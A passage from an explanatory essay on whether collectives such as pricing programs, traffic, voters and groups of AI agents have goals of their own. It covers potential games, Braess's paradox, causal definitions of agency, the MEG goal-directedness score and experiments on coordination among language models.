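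Okasha thinks goals could be objective, rather than a projection, if goal-directed systems share something inside. In his view, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. The pricing programs would fail this test, because neither stores the number 4 or compares the current prices with (4, 4). In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) doubts that simple goal-directed systems can literally have such representations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither an AI system's behaviour nor its internal states provide an objective measure of whether it has goals.

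An observer also has to decide where a system ends. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) gives the example of football, where the ball may start anywhere in the stadium and still end up in the net. For different starting points to lead to the same end, information about where the ball started has to pass to something outside whatever counts as the agent. The same system may therefore show goal-directed behaviour under one boundary and not under another.

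Suppose the two shops keep a record of every price they charge. Prices that start at (10, 0) and prices that start at (9, 4) both converge on (4, 4), but the records of the two runs will always differ. A system that includes only the current prices is therefore equifinal, while one that also includes the records is not. Once someone has drawn the system's boundary, whether the states inside it converge is a matter of fact. Calling (4, 4) a goal does not change what the programs will do next, so a regulator who has to predict their behaviour still needs to know their rules.

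### Goal-directedness as a real disposition

Tugby explores the opposite view, that having a goal is a real property of a system. He compares it to a disposition such as fragility, which a glass has even if nothing ever strikes it. This accounts for Scheffler's cat at the empty mouse hole, because a disposition can exist without ever being realized.

Tugby describes several problems with defining the cat's goal by what would happen if a mouse appeared. If the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse came out, the cat would abandon the hunt, even though it had been after a mouse until then. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it is not waiting for cream. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the definition trivial, since anything reaches any outcome unless something prevents it. Tugby therefore takes seriously the idea that the goal comes first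 and that it explains what the cat would do.

A similar problem could mislead someone who tests the pricing programs. Suppose program A shuts down whenever a person enters a price by hand. If an investigator sets A's price to 9 while B's is 4, A's price stays at 9, B's rises to 6.5, and the prices never return to (4, 4). The investigator might conclude that the pair had no tendency to return, when the test removed that tendency by shutting A down. A failure to return is therefore weaker evidence against a goal than it first appears.

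The marble also has a real disposition to return. Tugby suggests that only sufficiently plastic and persistent dispositions might count as goal-directed, and he acknowledges that a low threshold could admit most or all dispositions. A high threshold based on the range of displacements a system survives would exclude a mammal before it excluded the pricing programs. The programs return from any pair of prices, whereas the marble returns only if the push leaves it in the bowl, and a mammal dies if its blood loses too much water. The programs do badly only when someone edits their rules, so a threshold that ranked them below the mammal would have to account for changes to a system's dynamics.

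## Whether a group at equilibrium is maximising anything

Economists usually represent what a person wants by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that the person picks the outcome with the highest number. A group's goal might take the same form. If the members' separate choices together maximised a single function, that function would be an obvious candidate for the group's goal, even if no member knew of it.

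The two pricing programs have such a function:

P = 4A + 4B − A² − B² + AB

P equals 16 at (4, 4) and is lower at every other pair of prices. When prices start at (10, 0), P rises from −60 to −3, 11.25 and 14.81 over the next three days. Each day the programs close three-quarters of the remaining gap between P and 16, although neither program contains P.

### Potential functions

P also changes by the same amount as a shop's earnings whenever that shop moves alone, which makes P an *exact potential*. For example, if shop A raises its price from 4 to 5 while B stays at 4, A's earnings fall from 16 to 15, and so does P. An *ordinal potential* only has to change in the same direction as the mover's payoff, and stay the same when that payoff does. *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) also defines a *generalised ordinal potential*,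 which may change even when a move leaves the mover's payoff the same.

If shop A's owner started counting profits in cents while B's owner still counted in dollars, A's gains would be a hundred times the change in P, so the pair would no longer have an exact potential, though they would still have an ordinal one. A group can hardly lose a goal because one member changed their bookkeeping, so anyone who wants to treat a potential as a goal should rely on the ordinal version.

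Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of potential games in 1996. Suppose a game has finitely many players and strategies, and players switch one at a time, only when they gain by it. If the game has a potential, every switch raises it, so the group can never return to a combination of strategies it has left. There are only finitely many combinations, so the switching must eventually stop, and it can stop only where no player would gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley proved a converse, that if switching of this kind always stops, the game has at least a generalised ordinal potential.

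The argument depends on players moving one at a time and never overshooting. The overcorrecting pricing programs face the same customers as the original pair, so they have the same P. But when they start at (5, 3), P falls from 13 to 4 and then to −32. So a group that has a potential does not necessarily increase it.

### Testing for a potential

Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if and only if the gains of the players who switch add up to zero around every closed path, just as the climbs and descents cancel on a walk that ends where it started. It is enough to check the four-step paths, in which one player switches, another switches, and then each switches back.

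They illustrated the idea with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The row player's payoff comes first, and P is the potential.

| | Column defects | Column cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 (P = 4) | 9, 0 (P = 3) |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 9 (P = 3) | 6, 6 (P = 0) |

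Starting from mutual defection, Row switches to cooperation and loses 1. Column does the same and loses 3. Row switches back and gains 3, then Column switches back and gains 1. These changes sum to zero, so the game has an exact potential.

The three shops that cycle through their advertising times fail the test. The mover gains 1 on each of the six steps of their loop, for a total of 6. They have no ordinal potential either, because its value would have to rise six times and end where it began. So the claim that a group has a potential can be false, and we can check it without watching the group.

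Arefizadeh and colleagues give a version of the test that uses slopes, for payoffs that change smoothly. In the example of the two pricing shops, it compares how much A's gain from a slightly higher price grows when B raises its price by one unit with how much B's gain grows when A does the same. Both amounts are 1, and their being equal guarantees that a potential exists.

### What a potential leaves out

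In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest where both players get 1 and lowest where both get 6. It ranks the four outcomes in reverse order of total payoff. If the potential were the pair's goal, the pair would be aiming for the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

Subtracting the potential from Row's payoff shows why. The remainder is −3 when Column defects and +6 when Column cooperates, whatever Row does. Column's choice therefore changes the remainder by 9, but Row's own choice does not change it. The remainder has no effect on Row's incentives, so the potential omits it. The same is true of Row's effect on Column.

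*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) offers more support for a collective goal. It splits a game into smaller component games, each with its own set of *active* players, whose choices affect the payoffs in that component. The whole game has a potential exactly when, in every component, all the active players have identical payoffs, and the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs. In the pricing example, A alone controls 4A − A², and B alone controls 4B − B². Their choices interact only in the product AB, where their interests coincide because both receive the same payoff from it. Adding the three parts gives P.

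A potential game has the same Nash equilibria as a team game in which every player receives the potential as its payoff, and a player deciding whether to switch strategies alone would make the same choice in either game. The two games can differ when players can make binding agreements. Two selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma would agree to cooperate, since each would then get 6 instead of 1, even though the potential would drop from 4 to 0. A team trying to maximise the potential would reject that agreement.

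### What an oligopoly maximises

Economists studied this question in markets before they had a general theory of it. A monopolist maximises profit, and an industry with very many competing firms behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare, although each firm pursues only its own profit. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether a market with a few large firms also behaves as if it were maximising something, and derived the conditions under which its equilibria match the solutions of a single optimisation problem.

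Cournot's example of the owners of identical springs illustrates the answer. Suppose the water costs nothing to supply and its price is 12 minus total output. Social welfare is then the water's value to buyers, which is 12 times total output minus half the square of total output.

| | Total output | Combined profit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 6 | 36 | 54 |
| Two owners at equilibrium | 8 | 32 | 64 |
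| Highest possible welfare | 12 | 0 | 72 |

The two owners' equilibrium, with 4 units each, maximises welfare minus half the sum of the squares of their separate outputs. This quantity is an exact potential for the game, and it differs from both welfare and the owners' combined profit, neither of which is maximised at the equilibrium. With a single owner, it equals profit. With a hundred owners, each output is so small that the subtracted term is only about 0.7 at equilibrium, and the quantity is close to welfare.

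It is hard to see why anyone would want the sum of squares in the formula to be small. Monderer and Shapley asked what such firms are jointly trying to maximise and admitted they had no answer. Slade put the word "fictitious" in quotation marks when describing the function. It was mainly used to turn the hard problem of finding equilibria in markets that change over time into an ordinary optimisation problem, as in Slade's earlier article, *The Fictitious Payoff Function* (1989).

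The function isn't unique either. The two owners' equilibrium also maximises the product of their outputs multiplied by the price, and this product is an ordinal potential as long as both owners sell something. The two functions rise or fall together whenever one owner changes output alone, but they can rank states differently when both outputs differ. Outputs of 7 and 1 score 39 on the first function and 28 on the second, while outputs of 2 and 2 score 36 and 32. Whether the pair "prefers" the first state therefore depends on which function one picks, and no selfish move by one owner could settle the question.

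Slade did find that equilibria that are not maxima of the function are unstable, apart from exceptional cases. If a market of this kind stays at an equilibrium despite small disturbances, it is therefore very likely to be at a maximum of that function.

### A new road that makes every trip longer

In traffic, the function can improve while every driver becomes worse off. In Easley and Kleinberg's example from *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012), 4,000 drivers choose between two routes connecting the same two places. Each route has a narrow road, which takes *x*/100 minutes when *x* cars use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

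Now someone joins the midpoints of the routes with a link that takes no time to travel. A driver can use it to take both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to do this needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. In the end all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route doesn't help, since a single driver who did so would need 85 minutes, according to *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968. It can also occur when the link takes time to travel. In Kelly's example in *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks*, the link takes at least 10 minutes, and trips still lengthen from 83 to 92 minutes.

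These drivers are playing a *congestion game*, in which how desirable it is to use something depends on how many others use it. Every such game has an exact potential, and here it falls whenever a driver switches to a faster route. The potential is the sum of the delays that cars would meet on joining if they joined each road one at a time. A road with *x* cars contributes about *x*²/200 if it is narrow and 45*x* if it is wide.

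| | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Time per trip | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Total time for all drivers | 260,000 minutes | 320,000 minutes |
| Potential | 220,000 | 160,000 |

The potential counts only half of the delay on the narrow roads, because it leaves out the extra delay that each car causes for those already there. This makes the narrow roads look better than they are. Drivers ignore the same extra delay, since each compares only their own travel times.

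Kelly writes that traffic behaves "as if a central intelligence were directing flows" to optimise a rather strange function. A central intelligence that wanted to minimise the drivers' average trip would instead send 500 cars over the link and 1,750 along each old route, cutting the average to about 64.7 minutes. That pattern would not last without enforcement, because drivers on the old routes would need 67.5 minutes and could see others doing the trip in 45.

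Tolls can make selfish drivers produce the same pattern. Kelly shows that if each driver pays a toll equal to the delay they cause others, the equilibrium minimises total travel time. On the narrow roads here, the toll would have to be worth 22.5 minutes to a driver. Each driver would still be selfish, choosing the route with the least time and toll combined, but the function they jointly minimise would now be the one a planner would choose. If that function were the drivers' collective goal, the highway authority could change their goal by changing the tolls.

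Route-planning software that gives each user the quickest route follows the same rule as the drivers in the model, so if the traffic settles, it settles at 80 minutes. If the software sends all its users to the same clear road at once, it may overshoot, as the overcorrecting pricing programs do. A company that directed all 4,000 cars could impose the 64.7-minute pattern instead, but minimising total travel time would then be an objective in the company's code, so nobody would need to infer it from the traffic.

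Kelly describes a similar case on the internet. A computer's software sends data more slowly when some of it gets lost, which is a sign of congestion, and otherwise gradually speeds up. Each connection responds only to its own losses and has no information about how many others share its path. Theorists later showed that the connections together can be understood as solving one optimisation problem.

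Engineers can use such functions without deciding whether they are goals. In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) use a forecast of demand to design added delays that steer a congestion game towards a better equilibrium. They choose the delays so that, if the forecast is right, a good traffic pattern minimises the new game's potential and is therefore an equilibrium. They also report how far the potential can diverge from the common good. When delays increase linearly with traffic and each user is large enough to affect the others, total delay in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times that of the best possible pattern, and even in the best equilibrium it can be about 1.58 times as high.

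### A function for every system

A potential has to match each player's incentives, which is a demanding condition. Without that condition, a function that always falls as the system moves almost always exists. Conley's theorem, which Milionis and colleagues state in full, covers every continuous flow on a compact space, such as the space of all mixed strategies in a finite game. For any such flow, there is a continuous function, with values between 0 and 1, that falls along all motion outside the chain recurrent states, which are those to which the system can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. The function is constant within each connected group of chain recurrent states.

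The three advertising shops therefore have such a function even though they have no potential, and so does a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. The shops' function falls as they spiral outwards from the Nash equilibrium and stays constant along the six-step loop. In the rock-paper-scissors example, every state is chain recurrent, so the function has the same value everywhere and the programs "minimise" it whatever they do.

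Even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply, it is often easy to find a function that falls at every step. For the two booksellers on Amazon, one divided by the price of the fly book fell with every round. For the stocking program whose retraining led to its worst possible model, stock fell every month, so one could say the program successfully minimised stock.

Finding a function that a group always lowers is therefore no evidence that the group has a goal. The same problem arises for individuals. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, recalls that the theory of individual utility once threatened to become a "sterile tautology". Some economists insisted that people maximise their satisfaction, but in effect defined satisfaction as whatever people's behaviour maximised.

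### Fixing the function in advance

An obvious reply is to count only functions that are simple, that the observer names before seeing what the group does, and that keep predicting correctly when circumstances change. Conley's theorem guarantees only that some function exists, not that it meets these conditions, and constructing it generally requires knowing where the system goes from every starting point.

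Samuelson's work on utility followed much the same strategy, and he explained its value with an example from optics. Light leaves a mirror at the same angle at which it arrives. One can memorise that rule or derive it from the principle that light takes the quickest path. For mirrors, the principle has little advantage over the rule. But light travels more slowly in water than in air, so the principle also explains why a toe in the bathtub looks out of place, which the mirror rule cannot do.

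Assuming maximisation can also yield predictions that observation could refute. Suppose a firm buys 99 inputs, and it buys more caviar when the price of fertiliser rises. If the firm maximises profit, it must also buy more fertiliser when the price of caviar rises, even if nobody has ever seen the price of caviar rise. This is the same kind of symmetry as the equality of slopes that guarantees a potential for the two shops.

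The reply keeps the idea of maximising from being trivial. Its weakest condition is simplicity, which Samuelson himself considers subjective, but the other two are strict enough to rule out most invented functions.

Passing the test doesn't show that a system is pursuing what it maximises, however. Light passes about as well as anything could. So does a falling apple, whose path physicists can derive by minimising a quantity calculated from its speed and height, and Samuelson remarks that nobody is tempted to credit the apple with deliberate choice. The traffic potential also meets all three conditions, although no driver wants the result it describes and no planner intended it. Kelly's formula follows from the delays on the roads before anyone drives on them, it is a simple sum, and it correctly predicts the move from 65 minutes to 80 after someone builds the link.

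The pricing programs do less well when circumstances change. If someone edits program A to add 3 instead of 2, while the customers stay the same, P drops from 16 and settles at 14.67. An observer can construct a new function that peaks at the new prices by changing 4A to 6A in the formula, but this adjusts the function to fit the edit, which the reply was meant to rule out.

### A fictitious individual and a change of policy

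Many models of whole economies treat all consumers as one maximiser, a *representative individual* whose choices are supposed to equal the sum of everyone's. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified even if every consumer is a perfect maximiser. Proofs from the 1970s show that a group of such consumers may choose one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, and later choose the second when it could have afforded the first. A single consumer with consistent preferences would never do that.

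Conversely, a group can look more like a textbook maximiser than its members do. Kirman describes work by Werner Hildenbrand, who showed that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for every good falls when its price rises, even if some individuals buy more. This pattern comes from the spread of incomes.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that for the forms of utility economists commonly use, a group's average utility almost never has the same form as its members' utilities. In one of their examples, each person is equally cautious about risking a given share of a small or a large reward, but some people are more cautious than others. If half the group has a caution of 0.2 on the standard scale and half has 0.8, the group's average utility has a caution of 0.5 for a reward of 1 unit and about 0.24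 for a reward of 100. The group would therefore become bolder as the stakes rose, although no member would. Such a group may still be maximising something, since the average utility is itself a function, but its aims can't be inferred from those of a typical member.

A representative can match the group's choices perfectly and still not share its members' preferences. Kirman cites a 1984 numerical example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another, while every person represented prefers the second. Similarly, adding the link to Braess's network lowers the function that the drivers jointly minimise but leaves every driver worse off.

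Kirman's objection about policy is the most relevant to groups of programs. A representative whose choices match the group's today may respond differently from the group when the rules change, because a new rule often affects only some members. His example is limits on how much investors may borrow to buy shares. These constrain only some investors, so a representative constructed before the change no longer matches the market after it.

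The two pricing shops show how large the error can be. Without a tax, the two programs settle at prices of (4, 4), and one individual who set both prices and wanted P to be high would choose the same prices. Suppose the government charges shop A, but not shop B, a tax of 1 on each unit it sells. Once A's owner has updated program A to allow for the tax, its best response is 2.5 plus half of B's price. Program B keeps its old rule, and both prices rise, to about 4.67 at A and 4.33 at B. If the individual had to pay the tax, they would raise A's price to about 4.33 but cut B's to about 3.67, to draw customers away from the shop whose sales are taxed.

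A defender of the collective goal could reply that the tax should enter the function differently. Adding A's price to P, instead of subtracting the tax bill, gives a function that peaks at 4.67 and 4.33. But identifying the right correction requires working out how the tax changes shop A's best response, and the two shops' rules then give the new prices without the function.

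## Stricter tests for a goal that belongs to the group

A group can return to a state, or keep increasing the value of some function, without pursuing anything. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore proposed stricter tests for having a goal. Most of these tests were designed for a single agent, and every member of a group can pass one that the group itself fails, unless the group's overall result affects what the members do next.

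### Predicting better than the mechanism

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. When we take the *physical stance*, we use the system's parts and the laws of physics. When we take the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. On this view, a system has a goal if the intentional stance lets us predict its behaviour more accurately, or with much less work, than the other two. For example, hardly anyone could predict a chess program's play by tracing its circuits, so it is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and will choose its moves accordingly.

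Sometimes the mechanical account predicts better. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* gives the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a hole between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Someone who saw only the gas could predict it well by supposing that its goal is to collect on the left. But if the demon doesn't work on weekends, that prediction fails then, while an account that includes the demon still works.

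The two pricing programs fail Dennett's test too, because their rules predict more than a goal of (4, 4) does and are just as simple. A group with hundreds of members could pass, because following each one takes a lot of calculation.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, tested this on simulated voters. A total of 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute, each weighing the benefits of their own country's pollution against the harm from the world total. The researchers then changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting votes. They tried to predict these results by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. For comparison, they recorded the error from assuming that the change would have no effect.

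| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when assuming no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves: choose the level with the highest total value to voters, with payments that make honesty pay | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median: choose the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator: one voter, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Whether a country behaves like one agent therefore depends heavily on how it combines its citizens' votes. However, the baseline in this comparison is easy to beat. The correct answers came from a full calculation with all 1,000 citizens, so treating countries as agents could save work but not improve accuracy. Under the random dictator rule, some of the error comes from the lottery, which no model could predict.

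### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

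In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. Choosing right gives it a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will also choose left if, instead, the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

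A further experiment makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that reaching a particular square was only a means to getting the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But a thermostat together with its designers passes, since they would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process that trains a program as an agent, but not the trained program with its policy frozen.

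The two pricing programs have fixed rules, so they fail too. Now suppose each shop's owner updates its program whenever a different rule would earn more. Each owner and program together now pass the test, but the pair of shops may still fail it. Suppose the website hosting both shops adds a fee of 1 to each price and keeps the money. Sales depend only on the difference between the two prices, so the fee doesn't change them, and each shop's best response is still 2 plus half of its rival's price. The shops still charge 4, so customers pay 5. If the pair had been aiming for customers to pay 4, the shops would now charge 3. They don't, because neither owner gains by keeping the customers' price at 4.

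Giving the programs information about the group's result would change this. Suppose each program checked the average price customers paid the day before and lowered its own price by half of any excess over 4. After the fee came in, the shops would charge 3.5, then 3.25, and so on towards 3, until customers were again paying 4. The pair would then correct for the fee as a thermostat corrects for a cold day. To pass Kenton and colleagues' test, the pair would also need a way to revise its rules when they stopped working.

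Jørgensen and colleagues ask when a simple model that treats the group as one agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a detailed model of its members. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything, so they look for *non-trivial* agents, whose behaviour differs between at least two contexts. They prove that if no member's policy ever responds to a change in the other members' policies or in the surroundings, the members cannot form a non-trivial agent. The proof assumes that every intervention in the simple model matches one in the detailed model, and that the simple model does not merge situations that the members can tell apart. Under these assumptions, two fixed pricing programs cannot form such an agent. The result does not settle whether the shops' owners can, because their policies do respond.

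A group can also pass the causal test for a goal that none of its members has. Some learning programs combine an *actor*, whose objective is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, with a *critic*, whose objective is to predict rewards accurately. Neither has the reward itself as its objective. If one action earns 3 and another earns 5, an accurate critic predicts those rewards and the actor chooses the second. If the first action's reward then rises to 8 and the critic learns to predict this, the actor switches. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could describe the pair as a single agent seeking reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this description is valid for a one-step version. The description depends on the critic learning from real rewards, because with a frozen critic the actor would go on choosing the action that earns 5 even after the other's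 reward rose.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents can also merge separate agents. When they applied it to a person and a robot with the same objective, it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. A shared objective may therefore be enough to make several agents look like one.

The stocking program that retrains every month gives a mixed result. It does respond to a change in ε, which measures how strongly stock affects demand. If ε rose from 0.25 to 0.4, retraining would move the stock from 4/3 to 5/3. But an agent minimising the loss in the program's code would move it from 2 to 5. The program responds as if its goal were to match stock to demand rather than to minimise that loss.

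### Scoring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score that turns Dennett's idea into a number. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the amount by which a proposed goal improves predictions of a system's choices, compared with guessing at random:

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(choice | observation) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

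Here *n* is the number of options at a decision, Σ sums over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Each *m* is a model of an agent with the proposed goal at some level of competence, from choosing at random to always choosing the best option. Each model is as random as its level of competence allows, which adds no other assumptions about the agent. The score uses the level that best predicts the system's behavior.

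Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model assigns the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, to the two moves, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because MEG does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

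The score is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect. It also tends to be lower for goals that are easy to reach. In a simulated grid, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the goal grew from one square to two. More policies reach an easy goal by accident, so success is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at it.

A group can also score 0 on MEG for a shared goal when each member gets the maximum score for its own goal. Suppose two mice each have their own piece of cheese, placed on the left or right at random, and always go to it. Each mouse scores 0.69, the maximum, for reaching its own cheese. We can then treat their combined move as one choice with four options and test whether the pair has the goal of ending up on the same side. They do so half the time, as they would by chance, so the pair scores 0. If the second mouse ignored its cheese and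 followed the first, they would always end up together, and the pair would score 0.69. The maximum for four options is 1.39, but the pair can't reach it with this goal because the goal doesn't specify which side they choose.

However, the pair would also score 0.69 if neither mouse followed the other and the two pieces of cheese were always on the same side. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score reflects behaviour only in the observed circumstances, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. Here, an experimenter could put the pieces of cheese on opposite sides. The mice would separate if both were only after cheese, but stay together if one was following the other.

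The result also depends on which variables one measures. A program that prints 4 forever gets the highest possible score for the goal of printing 4, and so do the two pricing programs once they have settled at (4, 4). MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for this reason, scores for goals about a system's own outputs provide little information.

For the stocking program, the score depends on the proposed goal. Suppose the possible stock levels are 0, 1, 4/3 and 2, and the program has settled at 4/3. If the goal is to match stock to demand, 4/3 is the best level, so the program gets the maximum score of 1.39. If the goal is to minimise the loss in its code, 2 is the best level, and the score is about 0.25. A program with the squared-gap loss in its code would get the same two scores, since it behaves the same way.

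### Learning in unknown surroundings

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that Flint's definition of an optimizing system leaves out learning. In her view, an agent can bring about an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this condition, she argues, a bacterial pandemic and runaway global warming would count as the same kind of risk as dangerous AI, although they call for very different solutions.

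Suppose demand rises, so that each shop's sales equal 6 minus its own price plus its rival's. Each shop's best response is now 3 plus half its rival's price. Programs with fixed rules would still settle at (4, 4), but owners who learned from their sales would change the rules, and prices would settle at (6, 6). Each owner would then meet Kosoy's condition, but the pair would have left (4, 4) without trying to return.

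Each of the two owners wants to earn as much as they can. Saying that the pair's goal is to learn to reach the Nash equilibrium of whatever market it is in, rather than a particular price, adds nothing to the owners' goals.

The stocking program meets the condition only when stock does not affect demand. In that case, retraining finds the stock with the lowest loss, whatever the base demand.

Watson, in *Biological Theory*, judges whether a whole has more agency than its parts by how well it resolves conflicts between them. A whole can acquire this ability through experience, as the relationships between its parts change. Resolving a conflict can require giving up short-term gains for larger ones later, which the two pricing programs never do. In the original market, both shops would earn more at (6, 6) than at (4, 4), but the first to raise its price would earn less by doing so.

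### A record of the target

Because different goals can predict the same behaviour, some researchers look for a goal inside the system. In a strict version of this test, an observer has to find a record of the target, and altering the record has to redirect the system towards the new target. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 proposal, recommends tests based on interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

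*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides evidence for the first part. The study used probes, simple programs that extract information from a model's internal activity, on a language model that had to reach a goal. The probes recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and plans several steps long. The model therefore contains this information, but the agent might not use it. One test would be to overwrite the stored goal location and see whether the agent went somewhere else.

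Another experiment found no trace of a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. The researchers then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That program did no better than chance. The paper concludes that systems can implement the same goal in many different ways, so no common sign of it exists. But the failure of one method does not show that there is no sign to find, and this method examined only weights, whereas the language-model probes read activity while the agent was working.

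An adjustable constant does not necessarily record a target. Changing the 2 in both pricing rules to 3 raises the resting prices from 4 to 6, but changing both slopes from a half to two-thirds would do the same.

A group of AI agents could record its target in a shared document, or each member could have a copy in its own instructions. Separate copies show only that the members have the same goal. If someone altered one member's copy and the others noticed and corrected it, that would be better evidence of a group goal, because the way the members work together would be preserving the target.

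### Judgements that belong to the group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that any agent needs a representation of how things are, a specification of how they should be, and a capacity to act when the two differ. A group agent needs all three as a group, and its judgements have to be consistent enough to act on.

A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three AI agents vote on whether to release a software update, and all agree that they should release it if and only if it is both safe and useful.

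| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's answers are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike.

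The agents could avoid the contradiction by voting only on safety and usefulness, then deducing the answer to the third question. The group would then decide to release the update, a judgement that two of its three members reject. Or they could hold a trial vote, check the results for contradictions and reconsider if they found any. The members would then be responding to the group's judgements as well as to the update itself.

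Two pricing programs that only read each other's prices have no joint judgements to keep consistent, so they fail these conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues would not rule out a group for that reason alone, because they ask only whether treating the group as an agent predicts its behaviour.

### Coordination among language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures how far language models act as a group when they share a task. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After every round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate or see each other's guesses, and do not know how many others are playing. If ten agents always guess alike, their total is a multiple of ten, so they may alternate between 50 and 60 forever when the target is 53. To reach the target, some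 of them have to guess differently from the rest.

One of Riedl's measures uses *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The group's error is its total minus the target:

score = information that the group's error gives about its next error − the sum of the information that each agent's guess gives about it

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its future error better than the members' separate contributions can explain. The score can be negative if members duplicate each other. For example, two shops that always charge the same price would score below zero on their total price, because each shop's price alone predicts the next total as well as the current total does, and the formula subtracts that information twice.

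In the main experiments, groups of ten agents played under three sets of instructions. Groups given only the rules of the game showed joint structure in their behaviour over time, but their agents coordinated little. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, including details such as an occupation and personality traits, the agents developed stable differences. When the instructions also told the agents to think about what others might do, their differences began to complement each other in ways that served the task.

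The last result is good evidence that a group of language models can be more than a collection of separate guessers. It is weaker evidence that the group has a goal beyond those of its members, because Riedl gave every agent the task. The feedback also matters because without it, each agent could still try to help reach the target but would have no information about how to correct the total.

Joint structure can also exist without any goal. Two lamps could be wired so that each lights up if exactly one of the two was lit a moment earlier. If all four starting combinations are equally likely, the state of one lamp gives no information about what comes next, but the states of both determine it. Partly for this reason, Riedl also measures how much information groups of three agents jointly provide about the next error, which ties the structure to the task.

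### Whether goals can be measured objectively

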